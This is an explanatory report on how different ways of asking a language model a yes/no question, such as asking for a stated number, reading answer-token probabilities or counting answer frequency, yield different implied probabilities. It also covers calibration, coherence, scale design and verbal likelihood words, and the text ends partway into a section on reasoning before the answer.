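# How the form of a yes/no question changes the probability a language model gives

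## What it means for a language model to give a probability

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. People use these models to judge uncertain yes/no questions, such as whether an event will happen or whether a document supports a claim. They often need a probability and not just an answer, because what they do next depends on how likely "yes" is. There are several ways to get a probability from a model, and they often give different numbers for the same question.

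Suppose an evaluator gives a model today's weather reports and asks, "How likely is it to rain in Denver tomorrow, from 0 to 100?" The model may write "70". If the evaluator instead asks, "Will it rain in Denver tomorrow? Answer yes or no," the model may answer "yes" in each of 100 repeated runs. The result is 70% for the first form of the question and 100% for the second. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Whether the two results conflict depends on what each number measures.

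Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, note that a language model has no single probability for an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that even if models have such beliefs, the usual measurements may not track them. This report therefore uses a more neutral term, *implied probability*, for any number between 0 and 1 that an evaluator takes from a model's output as the model's probability for "yes". A *readout* is the rule that turns the output into that number.

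### Tokens, temperature and post-training

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street explain that, given any sequence of tokens, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each probability estimates how likely that token is to come next. To produce text, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?", it may pick "David" and then "Fincher".

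A setting called *temperature* changes the probabilities the software uses to pick each token. Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* that values below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and values above one spread it out. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At other temperatures, it in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If "yes" has 0.64 and "no" has 0.36 at temperature 1, then with the same model and question "yes" has 0.76 at temperature 0.5 and 0.57 at temperature 2.

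Developers build an assistant in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, web pages and other documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes *post-training* as selecting one character, the Assistant, from the many in those documents. *The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as still completing a text when a user asks a question, but the text is now a dialogue and the next turn is the Assistant's. This changes what a next-token probability means. If a user asks whether it will rain, a probability of 0.64 on "yes" before post-training estimates how often a document would continue with "yes". After post-training, it is the probability that the Assistant's reply begins with "yes". Neither is by definition the probability that it will rain.

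### Three readouts

Some recent systems, called decision models, return probabilities over declared answers instead of text. With an ordinary language model, the evaluator has to choose a readout, which is a method of getting a probability from the model. Three readouts are in common use.

A *stated probability* is the number a model writes when asked how likely something is. If the reply to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" is "75%", the implied probability is 0.75. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach such statements to its own answers, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy well. A model samples the written number token by token, as it does other text. As *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out,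 the digits "9" and "5" in "95" each come from a probability distribution over alternatives, so another run can produce a different number, usually a round one.

An *answer-token probability* comes from a *forced choice*, a question that the model must answer with one of the listed answers. The evaluator skips the draw and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Several tokens can stand for the same answer, and some probability always goes to tokens that are neither answer. Suppose the model gives these values:

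| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.52 |
| "yes" | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.30 |
| "no" | 0.02 |
| all other tokens | 0.10 |

The evaluator adds up the "yes" tokens and divides by the total for both answers, the calculation that Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, use in their benchmark of yes/no questions:

answer-token probability = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)] = 0.58 / 0.90 = 0.64

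The denominator, 0.90, is the *answer mass*, the total probability on the allowed answer tokens before rescaling. Li and colleagues record it, which is useful because rescaling hides it. The missing 0.10 belongs to replies that start with other tokens, perhaps "It" or "Based". If all of those replies ended in "yes", the true share of "yes" would be 0.68, and if all ended in "no" it would be 0.58, so 0.64 is a fair summary. If the answer mass fell to 0.09 with the same ratio between the answers, the formula would still give 0.64, but the true share could lie anywhere from 0.06 to 0.97.

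This readout also requires access to the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes an option to return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that several such models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

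An *answer frequency* is the share of repeated runs in which the model answers "yes". Measuring it takes many runs but doesn't require access to token probabilities. According to Foster, if the true share is one half, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 120 runs and 4.5 with 480.

Answer frequency is a noisy estimate of answer-token probability if the model answers immediately with a single token at temperature 1 and the evaluator discards replies that are neither "yes" nor "no". In the example above, 100 usable runs would give about 64 "yes" answers. The two measures no longer match at other temperatures. They also don't match when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final "yes" then depends on the particular steps the model has just written, whereas the frequency averages over many different sets of steps.

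Nuño Sempere's *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3* (2023), an early forum post, describes two ways to get a forecast from the model, using the question of whether Vladimir Putin would be president of Russia at the end of 2023. To get answer-token probabilities, one can end the question with "[Yes/No]" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no". To get a stated number, one can end it with "Probability in %:" and let the model fill in the number. Asking only for a percentage worked poorly, and first showing the model worked forecasts that began from a historical base rate helped somewhat. Sempere found GPT-3's probabilities mediocre overall and gave up on further adjustments.

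### Why the readouts can differ without any error

A respondent who thinks rain is 70% likely might always name the likelier answer when forced to choose. This respondent would give 70 when asked for a number but say "yes" every time when asked for a yes or no, so the answer frequency would be 100%. Always saying "yes" is reasonable, because on days like this one it is right 70% of the time, while saying "yes" on a random 70% of occasions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that behaves like this respondent also has an answer-token probability near 1, since "yes" is almost certain to be its next token. An evaluator would be wrong to take the 100% as certainty about rain.

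Current models come close to this pattern even when the prompt tells them to do otherwise. Foster told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and another the rest of the time. When reasoning was on and the two probabilities were unequal, four of the models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) chose the more likely letter in every reply. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. It raised Qwen3.8's average distance from the prescribed probabilities from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

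Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared asking the older GPT-4o to sample from a distribution with asking it to describe one. When told to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it produced A in all 200 calls, although it gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. On some tasks, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens was so wide that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, and the interface allowed at most 2. Post-training appears to be much of the reason. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully published training process, the distance from the target distribution grew at each post-training stage, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a scale from 0 to 1.

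These were instructions to randomise and involved no uncertain event. But the results show that a model can repeat the same answer even when the prompt contains the correct probability of 70%. How much the answers vary also depends on the task. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) found that GPT-4o mini's estimates about a biased coin were nearly deterministic at temperature 1, while its estimates of life expectancy behaved like draws from a distribution.

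Stated confidence and token probabilities can be only loosely related even when both concern the same answer. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence it stated in the same run. The experiment measured confidence in the model's own answers, so the result applies to yes/no forecasts only by analogy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies have reached different conclusions about which measure is better calibrated, and finds that the result can depend on how the two are compared.

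A bias is something else, because it moves the point at which the answer flips. Let *q* be the stated probability and *f* the implied probability from the forced choice. For a respondent who always names the likelier answer, *f* jumps from 0 to 1 as *q* passes 0.5. A softer version of the same behaviour, with log-odds(*p*) standing for ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is:

log-odds(*f*) = *a* × log-odds(*q*) + *b*

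A slope *a* above 1 stretches the answers towards 0 and 1, but leaves the flip at 0.5 if *b* is zero. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, a stated probability of 60% goes with an *f* of 0.77, and 70% goes with 0.93. The two readouts differ widely, but while *b* is zero they always agree on which answer is more likely. If *b* is instead −2.54, the flip moves to 70%, and a stated probability of 60% goes with an *f* of 0.21. The model then usually answers "no" about an event it rates as more likely than not. Increasing *a* alone would not cause this.

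An evaluator can't tell from a moved flip point which readout is wrong. It may be the stated number, or there may be no error. For example, if the prompt makes a wrong "yes" twice as bad as a wrong "no", a sensible respondent says "yes" only when the probability is above two thirds.

Other biases cannot be explained this way. Foster had models play a game, and in one version the payoffs favoured neither of two actions. In one of the two roles in that version, Gemma 4, with reasoning on, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. Li and colleagues found a bias towards "no". Judged by its answer-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Always naming the likelier answer would not produce this result, because a statement and its negation cannot both have a probability below one half.

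### Calibration and coherence

Two standard tests measure how good a set of probabilities is. One is *calibration*, the agreement between probabilities and outcomes. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the usual example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur in the long run.

*Coherence* is agreement among a model's own probabilities for logically related questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that checks a claim against evidence and gives a probability of 0.7 that the evidence supports the claim and 0.6 that it does not. These should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. The classical objection to incoherent probabilities, which Dawid also sets out, is that they expose the forecaster to a guaranteed loss. Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1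 if the claim is supported and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. The two tickets cost $1.30 together and pay $1 in either case, so the buyer always loses $0.30.

Calibration and coherence can each hold without the other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of calibration without coherence, adapted here to weather. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a model asked "Will it rain?" gives 1 on every day that turns out wet and 0 on every day that turns out dry. The same model gives 0.5 every day when asked "Will it stay dry?" Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities sum to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry days. Kato proves that calibration guarantees coherence only on average, and in this example the average probabilities do sum to 1.

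A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated. For example, it might give 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to a dry day, every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Before outcomes are known, an evaluator can sometimes prove from incoherence that a model is miscalibrated, but passing every coherence check doesn't show that it is well calibrated.

Calibration is also a modest standard. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a readout that always gives 0.3 is calibrated, and so is one that gives 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry one. Two readouts can therefore disagree every day without either being miscalibrated. But if it rains on 70% of the days that the respondent rates at 70%, the stated probability is calibrated and the answer frequency of 100%, taken as a probability, is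 30 points too high.

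## Asking the model for a number

When an evaluator asks a model for a probability, the form of the request affects the number the model gives. The request sets a scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and may explain what the two ends mean or which words go with which numbers. It can ask for one estimate or several, with or without reasoning first. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tried 17 prompts on 11 models, including prompts that asked for a percentage, a decimal between 0 and 1 or one of five letter grades. They found that the reliability of the scores depended strongly on the prompt.

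Much of the research on these choices, including theirs, measures a model's confidence in its own answers to quiz questions rather than the probability of an event. The model writes a number in both cases, so a tendency such as rounding probably carries over to event probabilities, but a finding about which scale works best may not.

### Why the numbers bunch together

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models stated their confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. The researchers compared this to how people write about confidence in the text that models learn from.

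Newer models do much the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for their confidence from 0 to 100. Three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's confidence scores, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

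The rounding is already present in the probabilities the software samples from. For two of the models, Dai and Wang examined the leading candidates for the number token and found that multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability. Even at temperature 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five. They attribute this to how common round numbers are in training text. Their evidence fits that explanation, but they did not count the numbers in any training data.

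Other tests used scales with awkward limits, such as 3 to 38. Only seven of the 36 whole numbers on that scale are multiples of five, yet those seven made up 58% to 68% of the answers. Some models had trouble staying on the scale, and 21% of Qwen3-30B's answers were clearly outside it.

Rounding can hide the effect of rewording a question. If the new wording would move a model's answer from 83 to 87, the model may write 85 for both versions.

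A preference for round numbers doesn't fully explain the pull towards the ends of the scale, because 50 is as round as 100. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) measured this pull with ProbCOPA, a set of 210 situations, each paired with a possible effect, such as a drought with contaminated water. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each effect from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models each rated it 30 times. People and models had the same guide to the scale, which described 16–34 as "unlikely", 50 as an even chance and 66–84 as "likely".

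People used the whole scale, with peaks near the bottom, middle and top. The models rarely gave ratings in the middle, although GPT-5 was less extreme than the others. The models' ratings were close to people's where people were nearly sure either way, but diverged elsewhere. When a new group of people rated 30 of the items, their averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, which suggests that the human ratings in the middle were not just noise.

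ProbCOPA has no correct answers, only human ratings for comparison, so the experiment can't show that a model's 85 is less accurate than a person's 60. It does show that labelling the ends of the scale and providing a verbal guide are not enough to get models to give ratings in the middle.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of the models' written reasoning, and in 90 of them the model considered alternative outcomes before giving its rating. A failure to mention alternatives is therefore clearly not the problem, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its number. Post-training is a plausible cause, since Jang and colleagues found that it narrows a model's choices in other tasks. Another possible cause is scoring, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites theoretical work arguing that tests which mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing over expressing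 uncertainty. No experiment described here isolates either cause.

### Choosing and labelling the scale

A scale with fewer steps leaves less room for rounding but can express fewer differences. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, adding a seventh model for this test. They scored each scale by how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 0 means the confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means it captures all the information available. The 0–20 scale did best for every model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on it, against 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale and 0.84 on 0–5. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.89, 0.82 and 0.78 on the same three scales.

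This result is less secure than its consistency suggests. The measure counts an answer as confident if, after rescaling, it is above a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value passes either cutoff, which may partly explain why these scales did badly.

The measured improvement in calibration also depends on how evaluators calculate calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. With ten bins of equal width, moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale cut GPT-5.2's error on the general-knowledge questions from 0.082 to 0.054. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

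A 0–20 scale is therefore worth trying, but the case for it is modest. It works poorly for rare events, because the smallest nonzero probability a model can give in whole numbers is 5%.

Moving the ends of the scale is riskier. Dai and Wang kept the top at 100 and raised the bottom, telling the model that the new lowest number meant no confidence. Starting at 20 made little difference. Starting at 60 lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43, because the models kept answering near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. An evaluator who rescales such answers will also misread them, since a model that habitually writes 90 has an implied probability of 0.9 on a 0–100 scale but 0.75 on a 60–100 scale. Even reducing the top from 100 to 97 lowered each of the six models' scores by 0.02, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that models especially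 favor 100.

The labels at the ends of the scale also help prevent models from reading it backwards. In early tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found that models sometimes did this and gave high numbers to unlikely events, so they spelled out the meaning of 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt. Even then, when they asked the small model GPT-5.4 nano for a probability with an explanation, one reply gave a 90% chance to an event described as "impossible".

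Specifying the form of the number also helps. In pilot runs where Dai and Wang did not ask for a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

### One estimate or five

If a single answer tends to be extreme, one remedy is to ask for several estimates in the same reply and average them. Jhang tested this on 240 pairs, each consisting of a short scene and a statement that might be true of it. For every pair, people had written one extra sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and passers-by holding umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain a less certain conclusion.

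Jhang asked for the probability of the statement with no extra sentence, with the sentence in favour, and with the sentence against, using a separate conversation each time. The direct version of the question asked for one probability. The other version asked for five probabilities and a weight for how likely each estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted average.

The tests covered 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and how it was run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, counts twice because Jhang ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. Two models run on a local machine answered for all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations for 120.

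Jhang measured how far a model moved in the right direction by averaging the rise after the sentence in favour and the fall after the sentence against:

movement = ½ × [(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½ × (*p*₊ − *p*₋)

Here *p*₀ is the probability without an extra sentence, *p*₊ the probability after the sentence in favour and *p*₋ the probability after the one against. *p*₀ cancels out, so movement is half the difference between *p*₊ and *p*₋. A model that gives 80% after the sentence in favour and 40% after the one against has a movement of 20 points. With the direct question, average movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points across the 15 configurations, so all of them responded to the evidence.

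Asking for five estimates and averaging them made extreme answers rarer in every case. The share of answers at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. Averaging itself explains some of that fall, since an average is extreme only if nearly all the estimates in it are. For example, the average of 98, 95, 90, 85 and 80 is just under 90.

Movement also shrank in 14 of the 15 configurations, by up to 13.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it grew by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The table gives Jhang's results for six of the configurations.

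| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate (points) | Change in movement with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 |
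| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |

It is hard to say whether the smaller shift is a defect, because the data determine only the direction of a correct update, not its size. If the shift in a model's probability falls from 20 points to 6, the model may have become less sensitive to evidence, or it may have been overreacting before.

The individual answers help to separate these possibilities. With the direct question, OLMo-2 gave the same number before and after 29% of the extra sentences. Jhang suggests that both judgments often landed on the same round number. With five estimates, these ties almost disappeared, but the share of moves in the right direction rose only from 55% to 59%, while the share in the wrong direction rose from 16% to about 40%. Correcting an overreaction would not produce so many wrong moves, so for this model the extra estimates mostly added noise.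 GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with right moves rising from 83% to 87% and wrong moves staying near 9%.

How the evaluator combines the five estimates also affects how much movement is preserved. In 14 of the 15 configurations, taking the estimate with the highest weight preserved the most, the weighted average came next, and the plain average preserved the least. For gpt-oss-120b, the three methods changed movement by +1.7, −2.3 and −5.9 points, respectively, compared with the direct question. Jhang made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test.

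In a smaller trial with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 30 other pairs, Jhang asked for five estimates without weights. GPT-4o mini moved by an average of 21.6 points with the direct question, 13.2 with five weighted estimates and 18.7 with five unweighted ones. Leaving out the weights restored much of the movement, but the five estimates were also much closer together. When Jhang required the weighted estimates as structured data with no surrounding prose, GPT-4o mini's movement dropped to 6.7 points. Producing a complicated format may itself interfere with the estimates.

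Asking for five estimates in one reply can't replace asking five times, because the earlier estimates can influence the later ones. When Jhang repeated the direct question word for word, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With five estimates per reply, the differences were 7.7, 9.5 and 2.0 points, so the answers were hardly more consistent. Repeated calls can reveal this noise, but they don't always reveal uncertainty. In a side test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same rating all 30 times.

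### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang also introduced each extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the direct question, the second wording moved the probability less in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The differences in the other two were consistent with chance. The second wording moved the probability 0.9 points less for gpt-oss-120b and 0.6 points more for Qwen3.5-4B.

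In all seven configurations for which Jhang reports this comparison, the models' estimates moved in the wrong direction more often after "Someone said that". For OLMo-2, the rate rose from 16% to 22%. Lower trust in hearsay alone doesn't explain this, because a reader who merely trusted hearsay less would still move in the right direction, but not as far.

One scene showed two college football players in a game. An extra sentence, meant to make a statement about them less likely, said the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B gave the statement a probability of 80% without the extra sentence, 0% when the sentence was presented as something "learned", and 100% when it was presented as something "someone said". Jhang interprets the rise to 100% as the model dismissing a claim that contradicts the scene.

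The experiment used only one wording of each kind, and "you learned" implies that the information is true. The difference therefore combines the extra weight that "you learned" gives the information with the reduced weight that the other phrase gives it. For most configurations, this difference was also small compared with the change caused by the information itself.

### Reasoning before the number

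In the trial with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Jhang also asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single probability. Extreme answers fell from 13.3% to 8.7% for the first model and from 18.0% to 10.7% for the second, and the stated probabilities fell by about two points on average. The models also became better at distinguishing sentences in favour from sentences against. The chance that a randomly chosen sentence in favour raised the probability by more than a randomly chosen sentence against rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.86 to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini. Unlike asking for weighted estimates, asking for reasoning first reduced extreme answers without making the models worse at this distinction, but the trial used only 30 pairs and two older models.

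Raising the reasoning effort of a model that already reasons seems to have little effect on its answers. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 ProbCOPA items and found no statistically significant difference in the median rating for any item or model. In Jhang's main experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave fewer extreme answers at high effort than at low effort (32.3% against 38.8%), and its movement was 1.7 points larger at high effort.

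Petridis and colleagues asked models for a number followed by a short justification. This differs from asking for reasoning first, because a model that follows this order, and does no reasoning beforehand, writes the number before it explains. The request made most models' answers more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models. It also led to some odd failures. When asked about the phrase "almost certain", the small model gpt-oss-20b once gave a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

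### Words such as "unlikely"

Instead of asking for a number, an evaluator can let the model answer "likely" or "unlikely" and convert the word to a probability afterwards. The resulting probability then depends partly on the conversion. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to 11 such expressions, ten times each, and compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people.

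The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree most about this expression, with some taking it to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50. The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than the human averages. The upward shift may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and could be due to chance.

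A table based on human usage therefore tends to give probabilities that are too low for a model's words. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", the probability it would give for that word is higher than most readers assume.

In one respect the models were more coherent than people. The numbers for pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely" should sum to 100 if the two words are exact opposites. They summed to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

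Petridis and colleagues then tested the conversion in both directions. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate query asked what number that word represents. The average difference between the first number and the last was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some difference is unavoidable because there are fewer words than numbers. But a model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse than that, all of them small (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). When models like these answer in words, readers can infer very little about the number behind the answer.

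The number given for a word like "likely" can also depend on what the sentence is about. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed sentences to people and to ten models of the time. In each sentence, a named person believes that something is, for instance, "likely" or "possible". The task was to estimate how probable that person thought the statement was, so whether it was true should have made no difference.

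Whether the statement was true made very little difference to people's estimates. For the six models that best matched human usage overall, the average estimate was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. The models were mixing their own view of the statement into their estimate of someone else's. The bias remained when the models sampled at temperature 1 instead of always taking the most likely token, with an average gap of 11.4 points for GPT-4o and 11.7 for GPT-4.

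These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The problem matters whenever a prompt contains other people's verbal probabilities. If a report calls a claim "possible" and the evaluator asks how likely the report's author considers it, the answer may partly reflect the model's own probability for the claim.

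## Forcing a yes or no and reading the answer

An evaluator can make the model answer yes or no and read the probabilities of the two answers, instead of asking for a number or a word such as "unlikely". This avoids the rounding seen in stated probabilities, because the probability of an answer token can take any value between 0 and 1. But the result depends on how the model starts its reply and on whether it favours one of the two words regardless of the question.

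### Taking a reading

The procedure has five steps:

1. End the question with an instruction such as "Answer with only Yes or No", so that the next token should be the answer.
2. Request the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position and convert them to probabilities.
3. Add up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes", and do the same for "no".
4. Add the two totals to get the answer mass, and check that it is high.
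5. Divide the total for "yes" by the answer mass.

Models treat "Yes", "yes" and versions that begin with a space as separate tokens. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of four such versions of each answer. The log probabilities have to be converted to probabilities, as in step 2, before they are added. In the rain example from the first section, "Yes" has a log probability of −0.65 and "yes" has −2.81. These convert to 0.52 and 0.06, which add up to 0.58. Adding the log probabilities first would multiply the probabilities and give 0.03 after conversion.

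If the interface returns only the top 20 tokens, "no" may not be among them. Any missing spelling is at most as probable as the last token listed. Suppose that token has probability 0.001, "yes" has 0.95, and two spellings of "no" are missing. Together, those spellings have a probability of at most 0.002, so the answer-token probability is at least 0.95/0.952, or about 0.998.

### Why the answer mass matters

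A low answer mass leaves the true share of "yes" uncertain, as the first section showed, and it also makes the rescaled value fragile. In this invented example, a small change in wording moves 0.005 of probability from "yes" to tokens that are neither answer:

| P(yes) | P(no) | Answer mass | Rescaled value | Rescaled value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
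| 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

With an answer mass of 0.02, half a percentage point is enough to change which answer is more likely.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which answer is more likely. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for this. The missing probability cannot change the top answer if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In the rain example, other tokens have 0.10 and "yes" leads "no" by 0.26, so "yes" would stay ahead even if all the missing probability went to "no".

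Lovering and colleagues consider an answer mass of 0.30 too low to interpret and start to draw conclusions above about 0.75. In their tests on the colour of a marble, post-training raised the answer mass of Gemma 2 27B from 0.54 to 1.00 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.38 to 0.80. Answer mass can also vary with the kind of question. Several OpenAI models had an answer mass of 1.00 on the marble questions but only 0.46 to 0.60 on short word problems.

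### Different wordings of one answer

Answer mass can be low because the model gives probability to other words for the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a correct answer that isn't on the list. When the question is which country in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" scores higher if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

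The same can happen to "yes". Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.30, and "Definitely" and "Correct" have another 0.30 between them. The formula gives 0.50, but counting the other two words as "yes" gives 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The error is large because the extra words all mean "yes". If "no" lost as much probability to words such as "Unlikely", the two losses would cancel.

Naming the two permitted answers in the prompt usually reduces this competition, judging by the high total probability that post-trained models give those answers. The evaluator can check this by looking at the other high-probability tokens.

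### First tokens that contradict the written answer

A model may also begin with "Sure" or a refusal, and give its answer later or not at all. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this misleads an evaluator. They gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten orders. They then checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer in the full reply.

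The first-token answer and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, compared with 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. On exam questions with correct answers, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens, so the first-token score understated what the model could do.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them, but showing an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased it for five of the six. With that example, Llama 2 70B's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the plain instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Evaluators who demonstrate the format of a yes/no reply should therefore avoid showing only one of the answers.

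In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust too, except where they already matched the first tokens.

This mismatch is now less common for short yes/no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) told five models to reply with one word, and 99.4% of their 152,788 yes/no replies contained only that word. In July 2026, Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models for *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. For most of them, more than 98% of replies started with a clear yes or no.

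There were exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear answer to 61.5% of the questions. Qwen3 4B did not follow the required format in as many as 96% of its replies until Hasan and colleagues restricted its output to the two answers. This restriction guarantees an answer but can hide a model's failure to follow the format, because removing every other token makes the answer mass 1. It is safer to measure the answer mass before applying the restriction.

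A very likely first token may also reflect a habit of style. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the post-trained Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems. When the researchers forced it to open with a less likely token, it solved almost as many problems. The opening tokens in that test were not answers, so the result is only a reason for caution with yes/no questions.

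### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons first, a single reading reflects only the reasoning in that run. The probability of "yes" for the question as a whole is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(yes | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(yes | question, reasoning)

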